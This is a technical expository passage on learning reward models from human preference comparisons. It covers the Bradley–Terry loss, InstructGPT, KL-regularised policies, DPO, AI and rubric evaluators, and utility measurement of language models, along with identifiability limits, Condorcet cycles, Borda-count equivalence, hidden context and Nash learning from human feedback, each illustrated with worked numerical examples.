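Maximum likelihood then gives a loss, a number for the engineers to make as small as possible. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, and in each comparison *y*₊ is the chosen response and *y*₋ the rejected one, the loss is

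L(*r*) = −Σ log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₊) − *r*(*x*, *y*₋)), summed over all comparisons.

A choice adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the model gave it a probability of 0.1, so the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

### A worked fit

Suppose evaluators compare three versions, A, B and C, of the assistant's report on its repair. They choose A over B in 80 of 100 comparisons and B over C in 70 of 100. The loss for the first pair is smallest when the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.8, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the score gap is ln 4 = 1.39. For the second pair, the odds are 7 to 3 and the gap is ln(7/3) = 0.85. If we give C a score of 0, B gets 0.85 and A gets 2.23.

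Nobody has compared A with C, but the model predicts that A should win 28 times out of 31, or 90% of the time, because the gap is 2.23 and the odds are 4 × 7/3 = 28/3. This step relies on Luce's axiom, which lets us put the three reports on one scale, with chances in the ratio 28 : 7 : 3, and assume that the ratio between any two stays the same when the third is absent.

Further comparisons can make an exact fit impossible. If evaluators also compared A with C and chose A in only 80 of 100 comparisons, the maximum-likelihood scores would fit the observed rates only approximately, predicting that A beats B about 75% of the time, B beats C about 65% and A beats C about 85%.

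The axiom is least plausible when two options are nearly identical. Suppose evaluators choose report A over a copy with a typo 95% of the time, and split evenly between A and report B, which is written in a very different style. The model predicts that B will beat the copy 95% of the time. But evaluators who divide over style may hardly care about a typo, in which case the true figure will be close to 50%.

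In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the gap between two options' utilities is determined by which gambles a person would accept, whereas in a reward model the gap between their rewards depends on how consistently evaluators choose one over the other. If every evaluator preferred A to the copy with the typo, a larger gap would always fit the comparisons better, so no finite gap would fit best. Because the reward model's gaps aren't based on gambles, a report with a score halfway between two others needn't be as good as an even gamble between them.

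The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of those scores does not change it. Any attempt to recover people's values this way faces larger problems, because the choices leave more than this constant undetermined and evaluators may disagree.

### Learning from video clips

Christiano and colleagues brought this method to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. Their agents controlled simulated robots and played Atari games without seeing the usual score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better clip or called a tie, usually within three to five seconds. The reward model assigned each step a reward based on what the agent observed and did, and a clip's score was the sum of its rewards. In the loss, a tie counted as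 half a win for each clip.

In the plain Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a wrong choice falls towards zero as the gap in reward grows, but people make mistakes even in obvious cases. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. They also fitted several networks to different samples of the data and showed evaluators the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, although in some tasks this was less effective than choosing pairs at random.

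Their agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight robotics tasks, using 700 human comparisons for each. The results were more mixed in seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the true score, because evaluators rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. The method could also teach behaviour that nobody had a reward function for. A simulated hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

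The experiments also show how what evaluators can see limits what a reward model can learn. The standard robotics tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. Evaluators can't see torques in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty from the tasks.

### From clips to written answers

For text, the reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. The new layer outputs a single score instead of a probability for each possible next piece of text. The model's only inputs are the prompt and the response, so if the response is a report that doesn't mention a hidden fault, that fault can't affect the score.

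In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used such a network to turn OpenAI's GPT-3, which continued any text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three stages.

| Stage | Data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Imitation** | About 13,000 prompts with model answers, many of them written by the contractors | A starting model |
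| **Reward modelling** | 33,000 prompts, each with a ranking of four to nine responses | A reward model with 6 billion parameters |
| **Reinforcement learning** | 31,000 prompts with no human judgements | The final policy |

Ranking was faster than comparing pairs one at a time, because a ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons. But these comparisons overlap, since each response appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons from different prompts together, the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned the particular examples rather than the general pattern. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from each prompt together.

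Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than "human values" in general. Following their instructions, contractors put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so their choices may differ from their personal tastes.

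### The penalty for departing from the starting model

In the last stage, the policy π tries to earn high scores without moving too far from the starting model, or reference policy, π₀. The objective to maximise is

the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL(π, π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)] over the responses the new policy generates. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

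The penalty is there because evaluators compared responses from the starting model or similar models, so the reward model may be badly wrong about other kinds of response. It also preserves some variety, since a policy that maximised only the score would give the top-scoring response every time. Ouyang and colleagues maximised this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The resulting models did worse than GPT-3 on some public language tests, but including ordinary text in the PPO training largely prevented this.

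We can solve the objective exactly. For a given prompt, define a new policy by

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*) / β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*r*(*y*) = β · log[π\*(*y*) / π₀(*y*)] + β · log Z.

Substituting this expression for *r* into the objective gives β · log Z − β · KL(π, π\*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π\*.

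The three reports from the worked fit show the effect of β. Suppose the starting model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Policy | Report A | Report B | Report C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Starting model** | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| **β = 2** | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| **β = 1** | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| **β = 0.5** | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

A weak penalty lets the policy write the highest-scoring report almost every time, which is good only if the scores are right. When they are wrong, optimizing more strongly for them can make the policy worse.

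### Direct preference optimisation

PPO needs a separate reward model, and the policy has to generate new responses throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid both. They used the formula that expresses the reward in terms of the best policy. The awkward term in it is Z, because computing it would require adding up every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels:

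*r*(*y*₊) − *r*(*y*₋) = β · log[π\*(*y*₊) / π₀(*y*₊)] − β · log[π\*(*y*₋) / π₀(*y*₋)].

We can put this difference into the loss for a reward model and replace π\* with the policy π that we are training. The result is the loss for direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

L(π) = −Σ log σ(β · log[π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − β · log[π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)]).

The engineers minimise this loss directly on the recorded comparisons. The policy's probabilities now encode the scores. In the table, with β = 1, the probability of report A rises from 0.20 to 0.61 and that of report B falls from 0.30 to 0.23. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 1.39 higher for A than for B, the same gap that we fitted earlier.

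Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the policy's implied scores rank the rejected response above the chosen one. Without this weighting, training could make the language model produce degenerate text.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. When people compared summaries from the two methods, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show how the methods compare on much larger ones.

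DPO is popular and has many variants. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as its main advantages. DPO still makes the same assumptions as a reward model because it uses the same comparisons and choice model. In theory, DPO and training with a separate reward model have the same best policy, but their results can differ in practice because a separate reward model can score new responses as the policy changes, while basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs.

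### AI evaluators, rubrics and written reasoning

The basic method has changed little since 2017. In the December 2025 lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy still presents fitting a neural network to choices with the logistic formula as a common approach. There have been bigger changes in who makes the choices and in the form of the reward model's output.

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often use language models as evaluators. Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with people's. When instructed only to pick the better summary, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and chose DPO's over PPO's 47% of the time. When the instruction also mentioned conciseness, GPT-4 favored DPO, choosing its summaries 54% of the time, closer to the 58% for people. With this second instruction, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of these pairs,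 while people agreed with each other on 65%.

A written rubric spells out such instructions in detail. Its items may include whether a report mentions every failed test and whether it claims more than the tests support. An AI evaluator checks each item instead of judging which report is better, and the reward is a weighted total. In a related method, constitutional AI, people write principles and an AI system judges how well each response follows them. Rubrics partly reverse the order of preference and utility, because a designer assigns points to the items, such as 2 for one and 1 for another, before anyone compares two responses. But the evaluator still scores the text of a report, as a reward model does.

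Some reward models write out an assessment before they give a score or pick a winner. This lets them work through a long calculation or compare a report with the test log, whereas a network that outputs only a single number has to judge at once. Van Roy suggests making people's task easier by having an AI system choose between two trajectories and give a brief reason, so that a person only has to agree or disagree. However, the person may accept a persuasive reason for a bad choice.

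To test a reward model, researchers give it new sets of responses in which they already know the best one, and count how often the model scores that response highest. Guessing is right half the time with pairs but only a quarter of the time with sets of four, so accuracies on benchmarks with different set sizes aren't directly comparable. A perfect reward model could score 100% if the right answers come from checkable facts, but if they come from people's opinions, disagreement between people makes the highest achievable score lower.

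Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If every comparison has a right answer and each contractor has the same chance of choosing it, this level of agreement implies that the chance is about 84%. Even a reward model that always chose the right answer would then match a contractor's choice only about 84% of the time.

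### Utilities from a language model's choices

Researchers can also measure the preferences of a language model. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues fitted utilities to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including "You receive a kayak" and one of an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each prompt, they presented two of these as observations about the world and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented every pair in both orders and usually repeated each prompt ten times.

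Their choice model assumes normally distributed noise, an approach that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and its own variance *s*²(*x*), and

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ([μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[*s*²(*x*) + *s*²(*y*)]),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. As in the Bradley–Terry model, a larger gap in utility means a more predictable choice, but an outcome with a large variance makes every choice that involves it less predictable.

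Larger models gave more consistent answers, and the utilities fitted to those answers predicted new choices better. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

Fitting utilities to noisy choices does not guarantee that a lottery's utility will equal the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes, so Mazeika and colleagues tested this separately. They found that the difference between the two shrank as models became more capable, including when the model had to work out the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average of the utilities of particular candidates winning. Jeffrey's theory requires this relation between the desirability of a disjunction and the desirabilities of its parts. It is a natural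 relation to test here because the outcomes are propositions of a sentence or two rather than complete worlds.

To find exchange rates between goods, such as lives saved in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve *a* · ln(N) + *b* to the utility of N units of each good. They then calculated how much of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another. By this method, one life in Japan had about the same utility for OpenAI's GPT-4o as ten in the United States, although the model's answer to a direct question might contradict this.

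The reliability of these figures depends on how stable the answers are. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, changed the wording, punctuation and option labels, and placed the questions after long software logs. For both GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, each model's utilities correlated strongly across all these changes. But the outcomes range from receiving $10 to global devastation, so the correlation could stay high even if many close choices flipped. Rates of exchange depend on those close choices, because they mark where the model is indifferent.

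The order of the options also affected the answers. In close cases GPT-4o often picked "A" whichever outcome it stood for, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't offer that answer, and count such cases as an even split. They show that utilities fitted after averaging over both orders predict new choices much better. This makes the interpretation plausible, but a model that has neither a preference nor indifference between two outcomes could produce the same pattern. A prompt that allowed "neither" or "I can't compare them" would help to distinguish this from indifference, which matters for Completeness.

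Forced choices may also be a poor guide to what a model does elsewhere. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer as a simulated assembly of American citizens would, with a larger language model playing the citizens. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but on open-ended questions it chose its own highest-ranked option only 30% of the time, down from 36.6%.

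## When many rewards fit the choices and when none does

Fitting a reward model assumes that the evaluators' choices come from one reward function and that enough choices would reveal it. But several reward functions may predict the same choices, even when the choice model is correct, so no amount of data can show which one is right. The choices may also conflict in a way that no reward function can match.

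### Changes to a reward that the data can't detect

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats each source of data as a function that turns a reward into data. If two rewards produce the same data, nobody can use the data to tell them apart. This does no harm if both rewards lead to the same result in use, such as the same best policy. The analysis assumes unlimited data and people who behave exactly as the choice model predicts.

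Adding a constant to the reward is the simplest change that can't be detected from choices, because it doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt or between clips of equal length.

A less obvious change is potential-based shaping. Give every state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), which must be 0 if the task has ended. Then replace the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a* with

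R′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Suppose the assistant runs its tests and then files its report, with γ = 0.9. Let the potential be 0 before the tests, 5 between the tests and the report, and 0 after the report.

| | Running the tests | Filing the report | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Original reward** | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.3 |
| **Shaped reward** | 4 | −3 | 4 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.3 |

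The original reward gives a small penalty for testing and puts most of the reward on the report. The shaped reward does the opposite, but the return is the same. In general, shaping changes the return of a trajectory with *n* steps by γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀), because the potentials in between cancel. If the task has ended, or never ends, only −Φ(*s*₀) is left. So if all trajectories start from states with the same potential, every return changes by the same amount, and comparing whole trajectories can't reveal the shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping also leaves the best policies unchanged.

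The data also don't determine the reward for anything that never appears in them. Suppose a later version of the assistant can stop after the tests without filing a report. No comparison included this step, so a fitted reward could give it any value. If the value is 0, stopping has a return of −0.5 under the original reward and 4 under the shaped one. An assistant maximising the original reward files its report for 1.3, while one maximising the shaped reward stops. Shaping the new step would subtract 5 from its reward and restore the right choice, but we couldn't tell from the data that the fitted reward needs this correction. For a language model, the reward for a response unlike any that evaluators compared depends on how the network generalises.

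### What each kind of data leaves open

Engineers can also use inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward from watching an expert perform the task. Skalse and colleagues work out what remains undetermined about the reward under this method and under several kinds of comparison. In the table, "logistic" means that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known amount of noise.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that remain possible |
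| --- | --- |
| **Logistic comparisons of whole trajectories** | Shaping with the same potential at every start; any reward for steps that the agent can't reach |
| **Logistic comparisons of fragments of any length** | Any reward for impossible steps |
| **Noiseless comparisons of fragments** | A change of scale and any reward for impossible steps; in some environments, much more |
| **Preferences between lotteries over whole trajectories** | A change of scale, as well as everything in the first row |
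| **Behaviour of an expert who makes logistic errors** | Any shaping; moving reward between the possible results of one action |
| **Behaviour of a perfect expert** | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |

Comparing fragments reveals more than comparing whole trajectories because an evaluator could compare running the tests with doing nothing. They would choose the tests 38% of the time under the original reward and 98% under the shaped reward. Real evaluators may struggle to make sense of that comparison.

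If the environment stays the same, most of these data are enough to find a best policy. Noiseless comparisons are an exception because they reveal only the order of the returns, and the best policy may depend on how a gamble compares with a guaranteed outcome.

A reward that fits an expert's choices in one environment can be wrong in a new one. Suppose the assistant's tests pass half the time, and the true reward for running them is 1 whether they pass or fail. A reward of −9 for a pass and 11 for a failure has the same average, so an expert who maximises expected return would behave the same way under both. If the tests in the new environment pass 90% of the time, the true average is still 1, but the other reward now averages −7. We chose −9 and 11 to produce this result, and other pairs that average 1 in the original environment could produce any average we like in the new one.

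Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Whatever average rewards we choose for the actions whose results now have different probabilities, some reward function gives exactly those averages and still fits all the expert's behaviour in the old environment. The proof needs rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. It doesn't apply to comparisons between trajectories in which the evaluator can see whether the tests passed, although those comparisons still give no information about steps that never occurred. Watching the expert in both environments would also help because, leaving shaping aside, the average reward is 1 at both pass rates only if passing and failing each earn a reward of 1.

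People may be harder to learn from than these experts. The results assume that the expert discounts later rewards by a constant factor at each step, but many behavioural studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate show that such an agent's behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify even the best policy.

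### The scale depends on the noise

Reward modeling estimates the gaps between rewards from how often evaluators disagree with the ranking, so the scale is only as reliable as the assumption about the noise. Suppose evaluators choose report B over report C 80% of the time, and report A over C 97% of the time. The table shows the gaps under logistic noise and under normal noise, both scaled so that the difference between two noise terms has a standard deviation of 1.

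| Assumed noise | B above C | A above C | A 42% chance of A, otherwise C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Logistic** | 1.39 | 3.48 | 1.46 above C |
| **Normal** | 0.84 | 1.88 | 0.79 above C |

An agent that maximises the logistic scores prefers the gamble to getting B for certain, but one that maximises the normal scores prefers B. Comparing A directly with B could help to decide between the two models, since the logistic model predicts that A wins 89% of the time and the normal model predicts 85%. No comparison can determine the unit of utility, however, because someone with twice the utilities and twice the noise would make the same choices.

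### Predicting behaviour somewhere new

Knowing an agent's reward may not be enough to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an observer who sees the agent's decisions, their results and the utility of each result. The observer doesn't know the agent's world model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what.

In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between two treatments and has the exact success rates for its current patients, 40% for the first treatment and 60% for the second. Among the two-fifths of patients with healthy blood pressure, the first treatment succeeds half the time and the second always. Bellot and colleagues then suppose that every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. They construct two world models that make the same predictions about everything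 observed so far but different predictions about these patients.

| | First treatment succeeds | Second treatment succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Current patients, both models** | 40% | 60% |
| **With the drug, one model** | 20% | 80% |
| **With the drug, the other model** | 80% | 40% |

The models differ because nobody has observed how patients with unhealthy blood pressure would respond to treatment if a drug changed their blood pressure. The observer can conclude only that the system believes the second treatment's advantage is somewhere between −40 and 80 percentage points, and so can't rule out either choice.

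An observer can sometimes rule out a decision in new circumstances. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when this is possible, and it is easier to meet if those circumstances were already common in the old environment. For example, if nearly all the patients already had healthy blood pressure, the drug would change little.

### Choosing questions that settle the reward

Asking the right question could resolve some of the ambiguity about the reward. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study a robot arm that learns from demonstrations how to carry a cup of coffee. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's distance from a laptop and from a person. Someone giving a demonstration may pay attention to the laptop but forget about the distance to the person. A standard method would take the demonstration as evidence that the distance to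 the person hardly matters.

Merker and colleagues use an earlier method to sort the features into those the robot learned well from the demonstrations, those the demonstrations neglected and those irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps its weight estimates for the well-learned features, discards them for the neglected ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks the person to compare pairs of trajectories, choosing the comparisons that should reduce its uncertainty most. The trajectories in each pair differ mainly in the neglected features.

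In simulations with one or two neglected features, the method recovered 13.0% more reward on average than the standard one after five questions. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. In a study with 12 people, rewards also improved when the robot told people which feature to focus on, and the two techniques worked best together.

But if the robot asks people to consider only the distance to the person, their answers don't show how much of that distance they would trade for keeping the cup away from the laptop. In simulations with one neglected feature, such explanations improved the results at first, but the results got worse as the robot asked more questions. Some participants also said they wanted to balance the features themselves. The method needs a list of possible features and can't ask about anything missing from it. In the study with people, the robot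 received the correct sorting of features in advance.

### Choices that no reward fits

Suppose evaluators choose A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each reward gap has to equal the log-odds of the choice, which is ln 2 in each case. The three gaps must then add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. But for any reward function,

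[*r*(A) − *r*(B)] + [*r*(B) − *r*(C)] + [*r*(C) − *r*(A)] = 0.

More data can't remove this conflict. The best fit gives all three options the same reward and predicts that every choice is even.

This can happen even when each evaluator's ranking is consistent. One may rank the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in the eighteenth century.

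An exact fit can also fail when the preferences contain no cycle. For example, when evaluators compared every pair of the three reports in the earlier worked fit, the log-odds from one report to the next and back to the first added up to 0.85, but an exact fit requires a sum of 0.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) examines how such conflicts depend on which responses the reward model can tell apart. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called its representation, and computes a score from that list, so two responses with the same representation get the same score.

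Let *p* be the true rate at which evaluators choose one response over another, and let *q* be the average of *p* over all pairs that look the same to the model. The excess loss is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the loss of a perfect predictor of the pooled choices. Dong and colleagues show that it splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = average KL(*p*, *q*) + average KL(*q*, σ(Δ*r*)).

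Here Δ*r* is the difference between the two scores, and KL(*p*, *q*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a choice with probability *p* and one with probability *q*. The first part measures what the representation discards, and the second measures how far the scores are from matching the choices that the representation can still distinguish. If those choices contain a cycle, no scores can make the second part zero.

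In the cycle, a better representation moves the loss from the first part to the second without reducing it. If the model can't distinguish A from C, their chances against B, 2/3 and 1/3, average to 1/2. The averaged choices no longer show a cycle, and equal scores fit them perfectly. The first part of the loss is then about 0.057 per comparison, and the second is zero. If the model can distinguish all three options, the first part is zero and the second is about 0.057.

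Dong and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of types of sushi and human judgements of chatbot conversations. As they gave the representation more dimensions, the first part of the loss fell and the second rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, which they take as evidence that a representation can be too rich.

The split alone doesn't support that conclusion. A richer representation that keeps every old distinction can still produce every old reward, so a perfect fit would never have a higher total loss than before. When the total rose, the cause must have been something else, such as imperfect fitting, estimation error or a limit on the permitted rewards. The experiments better support the more modest claim that disagreement between people leaves a loss that a better representation can't remove.

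### Pooling people who care by different amounts

A reward can fit pooled choices exactly and still misrepresent the people who made them. Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer A by 2 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer B by 4. The average utility favours B, because

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4.

If each evaluator follows the Bradley–Terry model, those in the first group choose A 88% of the time and those in the second choose it 1.8% of the time. A therefore wins

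0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−4) = 0.536

of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices gives A a score ln(0.536 / 0.464) = 0.14 higher than B, and a policy trained on it will favour the option with the lower average utility.

This happens because the logistic function flattens. When an evaluator's gap grows from 2 to 4, their chance of choosing their favourite rises only from 88% to 98%. If the minority's gap grew to 40, they would almost never choose A, but A would still win about 53% of comparisons.

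The calculation assumes that one unit of utility means the same for everyone, which the choices can't establish. The minority may care more about the difference, or it may care just as much and make fewer mistakes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't establish it either, because it gives each person a separate scale. Someone who rejects comparisons between people can't say that the reward model has chosen the worse option here, but they also have no reason to treat its score as a measure of the group's welfare.

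Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the evaluator's identity, mood or instructions. In one of their examples, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from customers, most of whom have high incomes. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly helps the majority, but students who need the grant to afford college lose a great deal.

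Fitting a reward ranks options correctly by average utility in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each option independently. They also prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, however many there are. If evaluators in the example always chose their favourite, A would win 60% of the time whether the minority preferred B by 4 or by 0.1, but B has the higher average utility in the first case and A in the second.

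### A reward model as a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks options by their Borda count, which is how often, on average, evaluators choose an option over each of the others. The result assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can give each option any score. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting rule of this kind in the eighteenth century.

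We can see why from the condition for the smallest loss. At the best fit, raising or lowering *r*(A) slightly can't reduce the loss, which requires

Σ σ(*r*(A) − *r*(X)) = Σ P(A over X), summed over all other options X.

If each pair meets once, the left side is the number of wins the model predicts for A, and the right side is the actual number. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must have more actual wins too.

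To see how this differs from majority rule, suppose 60% of evaluators rank three reports A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and that nobody makes mistakes.

| Report | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **B** | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| **C** | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other reports, but the reward model ranks B first. Because B always beats C, the fit needs a small penalty on large scores. B might be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but if the language model had never generated C, A would have come first. The reward model's ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses are in the data.

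The evaluators who favour A also have a reason to lie. If they all claim to prefer C to B, B wins only 40% of its comparisons with C, its Borda count falls to 40%, and A comes first with 60%.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues use conditions from voting theory to judge reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every evaluator ranks one response above another, the reward does too. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to reproduce the majority's preference on every pair whenever some available reward function can do so. The reward model in the table's example violates the second condition, because its ranking is B, A, C and the majority's is A, B, C.

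Ge and colleagues study linear rewards, which are weighted sums of a response's features, and assume that each evaluator ranks responses using their own weights. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), their main result is that fitting one linear reward by minimising a loss can violate both conditions for a broad class of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

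The failure of Pareto optimality is surprising, because a Borda count always respects a unanimous preference. It can happen because the reward is restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features. Any average of people's individual weights would preserve a unanimous ranking, but the weights that minimise the loss needn't be such an average. They are fitted to all the comparisons at once, and misranking the unanimous pair may improve the fit on the others enough to lower the total loss. Large neural networks are much more flexible than a weighted sum, so it is unclear how often they make this mistake.

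### Alternatives to one fitted score

When evaluators disagree, a reward model can estimate a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which some evaluators had been told to pick the more helpful of two chatbot responses and others the less harmful. The reward model wasn't given the instruction behind each choice. The researchers then tested the fitted models on pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

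| Model | Scores the harmful response higher | Picks the more helpful response to harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Single score, helpfulness data only** | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| **Single score, harmlessness data only** | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| **Single score, both** | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| **Distribution, both, ranked by average** | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| **Distribution, both, ranked by a low score** | 13.4% | 66.2% |

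The last row ranks each response by the score it has only a 1% chance of falling below, according to the model. A response that is helpful but harmful has a wide distribution of scores, so this rule penalises it. The distributions helped only when used cautiously, and ranking by their average did worse than the ordinary model. Under this approach, the data don't determine a single ranking. A designer has to decide how much weight to give the most unfavourable judgements, and a rule that protects users from harmful answers could also let a few evaluators block a response that nearly everyone else likes. The experiment tested only how the models ranked responses and didn't train a chatbot on those rankings.

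Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed a more radical change in 2024, called Nash learning from human feedback. It replaces the reward with a model that predicts which of two responses evaluators would choose. The policy is then trained to produce responses that win at least half the time against those of any other policy. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each submit a response and the evaluators pick the winner.

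In the cycle, the equilibrium policy submits A, B and C with equal probability. Against an opponent who always submits A, it draws when it submits A, wins with probability 1/3 when it submits B, and wins with probability 2/3 when it submits C. Counting a draw as half a win, its overall win rate is 1/2. In the table of three reports, the equilibrium policy always submits A, because A beats both others.

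Nash learning can handle cycles because it doesn't assign each response a utility. How good a response is depends on what it competes with, so the method provides no basis for saying that one response is twice as far above a third as another is, or for calculating the value of a gamble from the values of its prizes. It also doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one response to another. In the pooling case, it always chooses A, which wins 53.6% of the time, even if A would leave the minority far worse off.

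A third approach keeps the single score but changes how it is fitted. According to Dong and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) that suitably weighting the terms of the Bradley–Terry loss can enforce both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Weights can also address clones, near copies of a response that would otherwise affect the result just because there are many of them. Another method, in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), fits linear rewards that violate the two conditions less often than the usual fit does, and it also accepts data with cycles. It is not yet known whether this method can be extended to nonlinear rewards.

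The weighted scores no longer give the closest fit to the recorded choices, so their gaps are a worse guide to how often evaluators will choose one response over another. Pairwise majority consistency doesn't constrain the ranking when the majorities form a cycle, because then no ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. In the pooling case it requires A to come first, as the ordinary fit does. The pooled choices don't show how strongly each group cares or how to compare the groups, so someone who wants B to win because the minority cares more has to get both from elsewhere.

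## When choices reflect beliefs, partial information and error

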